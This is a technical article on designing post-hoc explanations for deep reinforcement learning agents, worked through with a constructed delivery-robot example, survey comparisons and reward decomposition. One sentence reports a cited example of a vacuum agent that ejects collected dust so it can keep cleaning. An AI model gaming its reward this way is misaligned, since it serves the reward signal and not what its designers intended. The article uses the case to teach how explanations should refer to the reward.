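# Designing post-hoc explanations for deep reinforcement learning agents

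## Why explanation methods built for classifiers do not fit reinforcement learning agents

A post-hoc explanation of a reinforcement learning agent explains why the agent behaves as it does, and an analyst produces it by studying the agent after training. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward or penalty, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the program is a neural network or several working together. Engineers have applied DRL to board games, Atari games, robotic grasping, traffic signals and the management of computer clusters.

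Nobody can read the reasons for an action from the parameters of such a network, not even the people who built it. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators with its 37th move, which turned the game. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recount that David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no idea why the program had made the move until he went through its calculations.

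Most available explanation tools were built for classifiers, networks that sort an input such as a photograph into one of several categories. An agent is similar enough to a classifier that the tools will run on it, but their output may not mean what it seems to mean. Understanding why requires the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and returns

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, this setup is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy maps observations to actions or to action probabilities. In DRL, the policy is a neural network. A trajectory is a sequence of observations, actions and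 rewards.

Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards from some moment onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; with γ = 1 they count in full. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

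### A constructed example

The following robot is a constructed example. Its numbers are invented, and simple enough that a reader can check each of them by hand.

On each trip, a delivery robot makes one choice, between a short route and a long one. Its reward is +10 for a delivery, −1 for each step, and −20 for falling or getting stranded. Either accident ends the trip without a delivery, after the robot has taken all the steps of its route. Rewards are not discounted. The short route (Short) takes 2 steps, and the robot falls on it with probability 0.05 if the floor is dry and 0.4 if it is wet. The long route (Long) takes 5 steps, and the robot gets stranded on it with probability 0.5 if its battery is low and never if the battery is full. The floor is wet on 20% of trips and the battery is low on 10%, independently. The robot observes the floor, the battery and a lamp that is on exactly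 when the floor is wet. Its policy ignores the lamp.

On a wet floor, the value of Short is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 2 = −4. The same method gives the other entries.

| Floor and battery | Share of deliveries | Q of Short | Q of Long | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, full | 72% | 6.5 | 5 | Short |
| Wet, full | 18% | −4 | 5 | Long |
| Dry, low | 8% | 6.5 | −10 | Short |
| Wet, low | 2% | −4 | −10 | Short |

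The agent's average return is 6.02. It takes the Long route only when the floor is wet and the battery is full. In that condition, V is 5 and Short has an advantage of −9. When the floor is wet and the battery is low, both routes have negative average returns, but Short loses less.

These are exact expected returns, whereas a real agent's networks only estimate them. The example includes the lamp because it correlates with the agent's behaviour without influencing it. Whenever the battery is full, the lamp is on if the robot goes the long way round and off if it does not. An explanation that attributes the robot's choice of route to the lamp is false for this agent, even if it seems sensible to someone watching the corridor.

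### How training produces the agent

A real training algorithm has to find a good policy without the table. Value-based methods do this by estimating Q. The best known, the deep Q-network (DQN), stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and samples from it. The network shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′) (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and a separate target network supplies the values of Q(s′, a′). The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

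Policy-based methods adjust the action probabilities directly, and many of them use two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates state values. The return that the agent obtained minus the critic's estimate is an estimate of the advantage, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from. On-policy training uses only trajectories from the current policy and discards them after the update. Off-policy training can also use data from other policies, typically earlier versions of the same agent whose transitions are still in the replay buffer. The on-policy distribution describes how often each state occurs when the current policy is acting, and it may differ a lot from the distribution of states in the buffer.

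### Post-hoc explanation and its inherited tools

An intrinsically interpretable agent has a policy that a person can read, such as a small decision tree or a list of rules. Post-hoc methods instead explain a trained agent without changing it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the usual reason for preferring post-hoc methods: a readable model often has less representational power, and the most promising applications need that power. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming this trade-off and cites a conjecture that opaque models are generally no more accurate than well-designed interpretable ones. But someone who already has a trained network and has to account for its behavior can only explain it post hoc.

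Researchers adapted four families of explanation tools from classifiers to reinforcement learning agents. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's output. Researchers can make one by blurring a patch of the image and measuring how much the output changes, or by computing the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a classifier, they divide the difference between its output on one input and its average output, giving each feature of that input a share.

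A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the classifier's outputs. People read the surrogate instead of the network, which is safe only to the extent that the two models' outputs agree.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan, they could use such an explanation to learn what to change in their next application.

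### What Heuillet and colleagues asked for

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed existing attempts to explain agents and concluded that future post-hoc techniques "should adapt to the requirements to build, train, and convey DRL models". They don't list the requirements there, but their discussion gives reasons why a general-purpose tool is hard to find, which are a fair guide to what they had in mind.

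Explanation methods built for classifiers do not fit reinforcement learning agents partly because an agent may contain several models. A request to explain "the network" is ambiguous for an actor-critic agent, since the actor and the critic compute different things and may depend on different parts of the observation. One saliency study of Atari agents dealt with this by drawing two maps over the same frame, blue for the actor and red for the critic.

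Explanation methods also rely on assumptions from the setting where they were first used. Training algorithms differ (a DQN, for instance, provides action values but has no separate critic), and every environment has its own constraints. Most of the methods that Heuillet and colleagues found suited a single task, usually in games or robotics, and there was no obvious way to extend them to others.

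They also wanted explanations suited to more kinds of people, from developers to the general public. Nine of the fifteen entries in their table of methods are for experts only.

They suggested the Shapley value as a more general method because it treats the model as a black box and so might work across algorithms and environments. That hope was reasonable and partly correct, but the method's later use shows that a tool can run on an agent without error and still explain the wrong thing.

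### Where the fit fails

Explanation methods built for classifiers can help explain an agent's action at a single moment, but they fall short when the explanation depends on anything outside that moment. At a single moment, a policy network works like a classifier, taking in features and producing one output. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) notes that methods that treat the model as a black box therefore transfer easily to explaining the choice of an action in a given state. A classifier method is a sensible place to start for finding which parts of the present observation influenced the present action.

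Unlike a classifier, an agent chooses each action for its later consequences. On a wet floor with a full battery, the robot's first step carries a penalty of 1 on either route, and the entire difference of 9 between the routes comes from later steps. A map of the observation could correctly mark the floor and the battery as influential and still leave out the fall that the robot avoids. The reason for an action can also lie in the past. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that must take a key to the lock of the same colour. It turns right because it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is in that direction.

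Shapley values applied to an agent's value function can assign influence to a feature that changes the predicted return but not the agent's performance. Beechey and colleagues examined earlier work that had applied a standard Shapley package to an agent's policy or value function, and built small environments in which the correct explanation is clear. In one of them, four squares form a block with the goal to the north. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. Moving north is always best and returns 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper, so the expected return is 8.5 if the agent's square is unknown. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the Shapley calculation on Q assigns the vertical coordinate −0.5. Yet an agent in the lower row that could not see this coordinate would still go north and earn 8.

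Explaining the value function can also miss features that determine the agent's action. In noughts and crosses, optimal play against a perfect opponent always ends in a draw, so the value function is zero everywhere and every square gets a Shapley value of zero, including the two squares whose opposing marks force the agent to block.

Applying the method to the policy instead avoids some of this, but doesn't show which features affect the outcome. Beechey and colleagues imagine a driver who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, at a junction where both turns are equally quick. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to the journey time. In a longer treatment, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) therefore distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those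 outcomes. They found that earlier Shapley work had often confused the three and had never explained outcomes. The Shapley value can still be used to divide credit, but an analyst first has to decide which of the three to explain. That decision hardly arises with a classifier, which produces only a prediction.

A classifier's training set records the right answer for each example, so an analyst can ask why the network missed it. Dazeley and colleagues stress that an agent has no such answer, only a reward to increase. A single reward is a poor guide to whether the action was right. On a dry floor, Short is the better choice, but the robot still falls on one trip in twenty, with a return of −22. On a wet floor with a full battery, Long is the better choice, but a robot that took Short would still deliver six times in ten and earn 8, more than the 5 from Long. To tell whether an action was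 a mistake, an analyst needs Q, many repetitions, or both.

Even an action with the highest possible return may not be what anyone wanted. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. An explanation of that behaviour has to refer to the reward function, which is not part of the observation. Similarly, if an agent crosses dangerous ice because it weighs speed above safety, a bystander cannot learn that weighting from a list of influential features.

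**States that depend on the agent.** Explanation methods for classifiers generally assume that examples are independent draws from one fixed source. An agent's action affects the next situation and all the rewards after it, and *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that this breaks the assumption. A different agent would have had different experiences, so an agent's logs are a biased record of the world. The trained robot never takes the long route on a low battery, so its logs contain no stranding, however many deliveries they cover. An analyst with only those logs could describe exactly when the robot avoids the long route, but would have no evidence that avoiding it prevents stranding.

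In this example, the floor and the battery level don't depend on what the robot does. If the battery carried over from one trip to the next, choosing Long would drain it, and the share of low-battery deliveries would depend on the policy. Any "average observation" used as a baseline for measuring a feature's influence would then depend on the policy too.

When a surrogate model takes over from an agent, one error can change the states it encounters next. This doesn't happen with a classifier: if a decision tree agrees with it on 99% of images, the errors on the remaining 1% don't affect the others. But a tree that agrees with an agent in 99% of states may choose one wrong action and reach states the agent never visited, where there is no evidence that the two agree.

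Dependence between states also makes it less clear what an explanation should cover. Vouros asks whether an agent's "response" is one action or a stretch of trajectory leading to some objective. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of interaction, which is very few for a field that studies sequential behaviour. Saulières attributes the low number to the influence of classifier research, in which explanations are either local (one decision) or global (the whole model), but this is a conjecture. The count for whole policies also overstates the post-hoc work, because it includes many agents whose policies are readable by design.

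Some methods for explaining classifiers need the training set, which Gajcin and Dusparic observe has no natural equivalent in reinforcement learning. Their examples are counterfactual search and LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near it. The closest substitutes are a replay buffer, which can hold experience from earlier policies, and a log of the finished agent's behaviour. These can differ. Suppose the robot picked its routes at random for its first 1,000 deliveries and kept all of them in a replay buffer. About 50 of those trips would take the Long route on a low battery, and about 25 would end in a stranding. A log of 1,000 deliveries by the finished agent would have no trips of either kind. A method that fills in missing features from typical experience therefore gives results that depend on which source it uses.

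Tracing a behaviour to the training example that produced it is also different for a reinforcement learning agent, because a record's influence includes its effect on the data the agent collects later. Removing one photograph from a classifier's training set leaves the other photographs unchanged. If one of the robot's early strandings is removed, however, the next version of the policy may differ slightly, choose another route on some later trip, and so produce records that never existed in the original run.

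**Incomplete observations.** An agent often sees less than the full state, and its best action depends on what it can see. If the robot is retrained without a view of the floor or the lamp, Short is worth 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4.4 on average, against 5 for Long on a full battery, so it takes Long whenever the battery is full. Someone standing in a dry corridor would see it choose a detour worth 5 over a route worth 6.5 and suspect a fault. The choice is correct given what the robot observes, and an explanation based on the full state would misrepresent the decision.

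Many agents use memory to make up for missing information. A recurrent network carries an internal summary from step to step, so it can act on something it observed fifty steps ago. The agent with the blue key would have to do this if the key were no longer in view, and a saliency map of the current frame could not highlight the key.

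## Choosing the question and the audience

The designer of an explanation has to settle which question it should answer before picking a tool. A saliency map of one frame, for example, can't answer a question about a key that the agent picked up earlier. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of design practice, treats an explanation as the answer to a question, usually a why-question, that depends on who asks it and in what situation. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a procedure in which designers first collect users' questions, then use them to choose the technique, design the interface and evaluate the result.

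*Questioning the AI* offers a ready-made list of questions, built by reviewing existing techniques and working back to what a user might ask. A list made that way will lean towards questions that those techniques can already answer. This is a handicap for explaining agents, because so many of the techniques were developed for classifiers.

*Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to bring two boxes to a goal on a 4×4 grid. It can carry both at once but always fetches them one at a time, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Any single step looks sensible, since a robot holding a box walks towards the goal. The reward function may explain the habit. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 350 per delivered box, while a second trip adds at most 12 steps, so removing the habit would have increased the reward very little. The obvious tool, an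 explanation based on the features of one observation, would miss both the habit and this possible reason for it.

### Six questions about one robot

Suppose the floor is wet, the battery is full, and the delivery robot sets off on the long route.

The question "Why did the robot take this action?" has more than one true answer. One answer gives the inputs that led to the action, which were the floor and battery readings but not the lamp, although it was lit. Another gives the outcome the robot can expect, a return of 5. A person who wants one of these answers may have no use for the other.

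The question "Why didn't the robot take the short route?" brings in a second action, so the answer has to compare the two actions (Short is worth −4 here, 9 less than Long) or give a condition (the robot would have taken Short on a dry floor). *Interactive Explanations* (2021) presents a debugging tool for learned bots that gives both kinds of answer. For a "why" question, the tool compares the chosen action with the bot's second-best option. For a "why not" question, it also searches for a feature value that would make the bot take the action the user suggested. The second-best option is always the one the user has in mind when there are only two routes, but it may not be when there are a dozen actions, and the tool would then explain a preference the user didn't ask about.

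The foil is the alternative the asker has in mind, and it determines which causes are worth mentioning. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a barn fire. Oxygen is a cause of the fire, but it doesn't explain why this barn burned and the neighbouring buildings did not. Similarly, an answer to "why Long instead of Short?" should cite the difference in return, whereas an answer to "why Long today, when it took Short yesterday?" should cite the wet floor.

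Someone who has watched the robot for a while might predict that it will take Long whenever the floor is wet and Short otherwise. This rule is right on 98% of trips and fails only when the floor is wet and the battery is low, because the robot then takes Short. A rule based on the lamp is right on the same 98%, so predicting well is weak evidence that a person understands why the robot chooses its route.

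One question is how the agent behaves overall. It takes Long on 18% of trips, exactly those with a wet floor and a full battery. A description of the whole policy must also cover rare conditions, which an observer may miss by just watching. Someone who sees ten trips chosen at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none with both a wet floor and a low battery.

The table of values justifies avoiding the long route on a low battery, but it doesn't explain how the robot came to behave this way, because the robot never had the table. An explanation would have to identify the records of the robot's strandings during training, which the finished network doesn't list, and show that they changed the policy.

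The question "When will the robot fail?" can be about its overall failure rate or its risk in particular conditions. The robot falls on 4.8% of its trips. Falls on dry floors account for 4 of those 4.8 percentage points, because most trips are on dry floors. The risk on a single trip is highest, at 40%, when the floor is wet and the battery is low. A manager estimating repair costs needs the overall rate, while a person deciding when to switch the robot off needs the risk in particular conditions. Neither can be worked out from the policy alone, because both depend on how slippery the floor is.

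People learn different things from different explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave groups of participants different explanations of the same game-playing agent. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 were in groups that had seen its rewards. The agent's value estimates also included penalties for attacking its own side, although the trained agent never seemed to do so. Answers to the first four questions would not explain this discrepancy. The researchers traced it to the training algorithm, SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent takes while exploring, including its mistakes.

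### How surveys divide the field

Designers will probably look for methods in surveys, which classify them differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses three categories. Feature importance covers the immediate context of single actions. "Learning process and MDP" covers the influence of training experience and of the decision problem, including its rewards. Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence or an action) and how they explain it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses four levels: features of the observation, critical states in a trajectory, influential training data, and models that are readable by design.

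These schemes overlap less than their names suggest. Milani and colleagues put EDGE, a method that predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered for it, under learning process and MDP, while Saulières puts it under sequences and Cheng and colleagues put it under states. Milani and colleagues classify CUSTARD, which trains an agent to build a decision tree as it learns to act, as feature importance, while Saulières classifies it as policy-level and Cheng and colleagues classify it as model-level. Saulières reasons that the tree explains single actions, but its main product is a readable policy.

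This affects "Why not?" the most. Milani and colleagues classify changes to an observation that would alter the action under "feature importance", and most comparisons of two actions' consequences under "learning process and MDP". Saulières puts both under "actions". None of the three has a category for failure, though each includes methods for finding or diagnosing failures. Two of them have a place for the question of origin, but Saulières's does not.

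The division by Milani and colleagues is the most useful for planning because they also describe what each category leaves out. Feature importance explains individual choices but not plans or subtasks. Policy-level summaries necessarily drop detail. Explanations from the learning process generally need information gathered during training, or a reward function split into meaningful parts beforehand, so a team that waits until after training may be unable to produce them. Milani and colleagues also want researchers to state which questions a method can answer, so that users don't mistake a correlation for a cause.

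Research is spread unevenly across the questions, but less so than Saulières's totals suggest. In the October 2026 journal version of the survey, which covers papers up to 2024, 54 of the 176 policy-level works train a policy that is readable by design, and another 33 rely on a decision problem whose rewards, dynamics or states are readable from the start. Excluding both groups leaves 89 policy-level works, compared with 90 works on single actions.

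Either way, only 13 entries cover sequences. Saulières conjectures that this shortage comes from copying classifier methods. The works on actions give the conjecture some support, since 54 of them look for important features of the observation, as one would with a classifier, and only 31 explain an action by what it is expected to lead to. But researchers may also have avoided sequences because they are harder to explain, and publication counts can't distinguish between these two reasons. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and found only 17 papers on how a policy came to be what it is and 3 on what an agent is optimising.

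### Making a recurring behaviour the thing explained

Rachum and colleagues argue that explanations usually target either a single action or the whole policy, which leaves a gap between the two. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. Its operators want to know why it plays the song so often. No single play needs explaining, because there is nothing wrong with the song, and an explanation of the whole policy would be too broad because it would also cover every other recommendation.

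Their proposal, Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning (BXRL), makes such a habit the thing to explain. A behaviour in this sense consists of actions, recurs over many episodes, comes in degrees and has a limited scope. Formally, a behaviour measure is any function from a policy to a number,

m : Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of possible policies and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In their examples, m is an average over a fixed set of observations D:

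m(π) = E[g(π(· | o))], with o drawn from D.

Here g turns the action probabilities into a score. For tailgating, D contains observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead, and g is the probability that the car does anything other than slow down. The question "Why does it tailgate?" then becomes "Why is m high?" Because D is fixed, an analyst can compute m without any new driving and calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change m.

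The choice of measure does a lot of the work, as the delivery robot shows. Let m be the probability of taking Long, averaged over wet-floor trips. The robot scores 0.9. The version retrained without a view of the floor or the lamp also scores 0.9, because it takes Long whenever the battery is full, yet it isn't avoiding wet floors at all. Rachum and colleagues also define contrastive measures, and one of these separates the two robots:

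m(π) = π(Long | wet, full) − π(Long | dry, full)

This is 1 for the original robot and 0 for the retrained one.

All of these measures describe choices. A fall is an outcome, so a developer who wants to know why the robot falls so often must first rephrase the question as one about taking Short. The formal definition also covers expected return, which is a function from policies to numbers, but Rachum and colleagues deliberately exclude consequences to avoid the need for simulation.

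They test the idea on a simulated highway. Over the first 4 million time steps of training, the driving agent learned to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up, and the reward for speed outweighed the additional collisions. To measure the collision behaviour, they picked six observations in which the agent's action had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. They present the measure only as a proof of concept, and six hand-picked observations are weak evidence. They also note that a measure of overtaking based on observations 20 metres behind another car could miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, and that a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never visits.

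BXRL formulates a problem but does not yet solve it. Rachum and colleagues work out how three existing methods could target m: one traces training records, one divides credit among features, and one looks for the smallest change to the policy. They implement none of them and leave developing and comparing methods to future work.

### Who is asking

Heuillet and colleagues distinguish five audiences, following a scheme for machine learning in general. The first two columns below summarise their list, and the third applies it to the delivery robot.

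| Audience | Purpose of an explanation | What they need to decide about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts who work with the system | Judge whether to trust it; gain scientific knowledge | When to let it choose the route and when to overrule it |
| People affected by its decisions | Understand their situation; check that decisions are fair | Whether to step aside, or to complain about a late delivery |
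| Developers and researchers | Improve the product; add functions | Whether to change the sensors, the reward or the training data |
| Executives | Assess compliance; understand how the company uses AI | Whether to deploy it, and in which buildings |
| Regulators | Certify and audit compliance with the law | Whether the evidence on accidents is good enough to approve it |

An explanation can be valuable to one group and useless to another. Heuillet and colleagues note that a developer may care whether a model transfers to other tasks, because that saves training time, while a user may never notice. Audiences also need different amounts of detail. A person in the corridor wants to know whether the robot is about to come past and doesn't need its action values. A developer who is told only that the robot "avoids wet floors" won't know that it makes an exception when its battery is low, and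 the next bug might be in that exception.

A person's role doesn't determine what they will ask, though. An executive reading an accident report may ask why the robot took one route, and a developer may only want to know how often it falls. The list also comes from a field that typically explains single predictions, so it doesn't distinguish a user who meets the robot once from one who works beside it for a year. It is safer to write down the decision a person faces and derive the question from that.

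### From question to method

The designer's access to the system then limits which explanations they can offer. Some methods don't need the weights (the trained network's parameters) if they can run the agent on chosen inputs. A simulator lets the designer try actions that the agent avoids, which logs of its normal operation don't allow. Reward code shows what training encouraged. The last column of the table gives a result to aim for. The designer should set this target before seeing any explanation, because almost any output looks reasonable afterwards.

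| Question | Suitable kind of method | Access required | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Attribution to features; breakdown of expected reward | Ability to run the agent, or weights for gradients; logs for a baseline; reward code for the breakdown | Changing the named features changes the action. For the robot: floor and battery, never the lamp |
| Why not another? | Comparison of outcomes; counterfactual observation | Simulator that can start from the same state, or reliable action values; ability to run the agent | Repeated trials of both actions confirm the claimed gap, here 9 points; the agent switches under the stated condition |
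| What will it do next? | Examples of similar situations; simple rules | Logs; ability to run the agent on new observations | People predict unseen cases correctly, including a wet floor with a low battery |
| How does it behave overall? | Policy summary; surrogate | Logs of the agent's own behaviour; simulator to test a surrogate | The description covers rare conditions; a surrogate in control earns a similar return |
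| Why does it have this habit? | Behaviour measure, with an explanation method adapted to it | Weights; a fixed set of relevant observations; training records if the answer lies in training | The measure separates agents with and without the habit, and changes when the supposed cause does |
| How did it come to behave so? | Training-data attribution; comparison of checkpoints | Weights at several checkpoints; training logs; reward code; simulator for retraining | Retraining without the named records weakens the behaviour |
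| When will it fail? | Search for failures; analysis of critical states | Simulator covering rare conditions; accident logs; a definition of failure, which reward code may not contain | Predicted failure rates hold on new trips: for Short, 5% on dry floors and 40% on wet ones |

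## What to record and prepare while the agent is built

An analyst who studies an agent after training can use only what its builders kept. For example, if the delivery robot's team deleted the training log, nobody can find out which strandings led the robot to avoid the long route on a low battery. Most of the useful records are easy to save during training but hard or impossible to rebuild later, so a team should decide which to keep before the first serious run.

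### Reward components

Training code usually adds up the parts of the reward and passes the agent a single number. The log should keep the parts too, because without them an analyst may be unable to divide a predicted return into delivery, time and damage. The robot is an exception because its trips have only four possible returns (8, 5, −22 and −25), and each can arise in only one way. A total reveals very little about its parts when there are many of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) mentions an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth.

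The log should record the reward in the smallest parts available, with falls separate from strandings, because an analyst can add the parts together later but can't recover them from a total. It should also hold raw values. For example, DQN agents for Atari games clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 10 looks the same as a reward of 1.

A team that logged only total rewards may still be able to recover the separate components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite a trained controller's reward code so that it returns each component separately. The team would need the version of the code used in training and states to run it on.

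### Seeds, actions and exact replay

If a team keeps the agent's training frames, or the means to regenerate them, it can check the agent's inputs before its behaviour changed and use its training experience as a baseline for missing features. Many Atari agents take greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, at one byte per pixel. Each frame takes 7,056 bytes, so the frames from 10 million steps take about 71 GB. If the simulator replays exactly, the team can store the random seeds and actions instead and regenerate the frames from them. Ten million one-byte actions take 10 MB, and the seeds, one per episode, add very little.

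The log should include the actions as well as the seeds. A seed reproduces the actions only if the policy network runs again with identical arithmetic. When two actions score almost equally, a rounding difference in the tenth decimal place can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the episode may then differ too.

Many things can prevent exact replay. A simulator may use more than one random number generator, and replay can fail if even one is unseeded. Parallel workers can finish in a different order each time. Some simulators tie their physics to the computer's clock, so a busy machine changes the outcome. A new version of the simulator, or of a library it uses, may change a rule or a rounding step. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which can change the last digits of a floating-point sum. A physical robot's runs can't be replayed at all,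 so its team has to store the observations.

A team can look for these problems before training by recording some play and replaying it. Saving an eight-byte checksum of the simulator's state every 1,000 steps during training takes 80 kB over the whole run and lets the team find roughly where a replay first differs from the original. If the replay test before training fails, storing 71 GB is manageable for one run, though perhaps not for a few hundred.

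Replaying the learning, so that the same experiences produce the same agent, is harder than replaying the environment, which only recovers what the agent saw. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did it in *D'BEAST* for a simulated driving agent that used a table of action values instead of a network. For each update, they logged the transition, the size of the learning step, the episode and step number, whether the agent or a rule-based teacher chose the action, and a label for events such as leaving the road. They also recorded whether an episode had really ended or only hit its time limit, because the update rule treats the two differently.

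Starting from the same initial table, the replay reproduced the trained table exactly, which made it possible to drop single experiences and see what changed. For a deep network, the log would also have to list which transitions went into each batch, and the arithmetic would have to match the original run's. Even a perfect replay holds the rest of the log fixed, so, as Irfan and colleagues point out, it can't show how the agent would have explored, or when the teacher would have stepped in, without the dropped experience.

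### Simulator states, checkpoints and training records

To answer "Why not the short route?", an analyst can return the simulator to the moment when the agent chose and try the other action. This doesn't work if the simulator can only restart from the beginning of an episode and doesn't replay exactly. A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as velocities, the state of the random number generator, and the agent's memory if it has one.

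Restoring the random number generator's state exposes both actions to the same random events, while restarting many times with fresh seeds gives an average return for each action. The robot's analyst needs the average, because the short route on a wet floor returns either 8 or −22. With a hundred restarts, the mean has a standard error of about 1.5 points around the true value of −4, which is accurate enough to confirm a gap of 9 points. Saving one state every 10,000 steps is enough if the actions in between can be replayed.

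An analyst can't find out when a behaviour appeared without checkpoints saved during training. The highway agent that Rachum and colleagues studied learned to slow down before it learned to speed up, but its final network doesn't show this order.

A checkpoint that holds only the policy's weights is enough for examining past behaviour but not for resuming training, which an analyst must do to test whether a batch of experience caused a change. Adam, a common optimiser, scales each weight's updates using running averages of its past gradients. If these averages restart at zero, the resumed run takes different steps from the original, and the analyst can't separate this effect from the effect of removing the experience. Adam keeps two averages per weight, so saving them triples the file size, from 8 MB to 24 MB for a network with 2 million four-byte weights.

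The checkpoint should also include the target network, the exploration rate and the critic. The critic is easy to leave out, since an actor can run without it. A replay buffer of a million frames adds 7 GB to every checkpoint, but it can be rebuilt from a log that replays exactly.

Training records need to include their original content, meaning the observation or text, and not just an identifier or a row of numbers. Methods that trace behaviour back to training return a list of influential records, which people can't interpret unless they can look up the content. This also applies to language models, many of which train on scores from a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high score by finding similar comparisons in the reward model's training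 data, which the team can show only if it has kept the prompts and answers.

### A critic with one output per reward type

Reward decomposition trains a critic to predict each part of the return separately. For the robot, the action value becomes a sum of three:

Q(s, a) = Q_delivery(s, a) + Q_time(s, a) + Q_damage(s, a)

In a neural network, each reward type gets its own outputs, one per action, and the types can share the earlier layers.

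The parts only describe the agent correctly if they all refer to the same future behaviour. The DQN variant in Juozapaitis and colleagues ensures this by first finding a⁺, the next action with the highest total value. The algorithm then moves each part towards its own reward plus its own value for that shared action:

Q_c(s, a) → r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here c is the reward type and s′ is the next state. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), uses a separate best next action for each reward type. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world, where the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ran out. The split values showed why. The gold output predicted a later trip to the gold, and the treasure output predicted one to the treasure, so the total for hitting the wall included both rewards, whereas stepping up to the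 treasure would have ended the episode without the gold.

SARSA learns component values that are consistent with one another, but because it also learns from exploratory actions, those values describe an agent that makes more mistakes than the one people will see. This caused the unexpected penalties in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the shared-action rule converges to the correct parts when the values are stored in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid world, which is small enough to solve exactly, the parts learned with the shared-action rule and with SARSA came very close to the true ones, while HRA's remained far from them.

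### Reward differences and minimal sufficient reasons

A reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts one action's parts from another's. These are the parts for the robot on a wet floor with a full battery.

| Reward type | Long | Short | Long minus Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | +4 |
| Time | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Damage | 0 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | +8 |
| Total | 5 | −4 | +9 |

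A list of three differences is easy to read, but people need a shorter list when there are ten or more. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) for this purpose. Let d be the sum of the chosen action's disadvantages, here 3. The positive half of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d, and if several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is used. Delivery (+4) and damage (+8) each exceed 3 on their own, so the minimal sufficient reason is damage, the larger of the two. The robot takes the long way because the damage it avoids outweighs the extra time.

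The negative half shows why all those advantages are necessary. It consists of the fewest disadvantages that together exceed the sum of the positive set without its smallest member. The robot's positive set has one member, so this sum is 0 and the disadvantage in time exceeds it.

A sufficient reason may not be a necessary one. If accidents carried no penalty, the long route would still score 1 point more than the short one, because the robot delivers more often that way. A manager told only about damage might pad the robot and retrain it, expecting it to take the short route, but it would still take the long one.

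Sometimes one action is better in every respect. On a wet floor with a low battery, for example, Short beats Long by 1 on delivery, 3 on time and 2 on damage. Juozapaitis and colleagues mark such cases by leaving both halves of the MSX empty.

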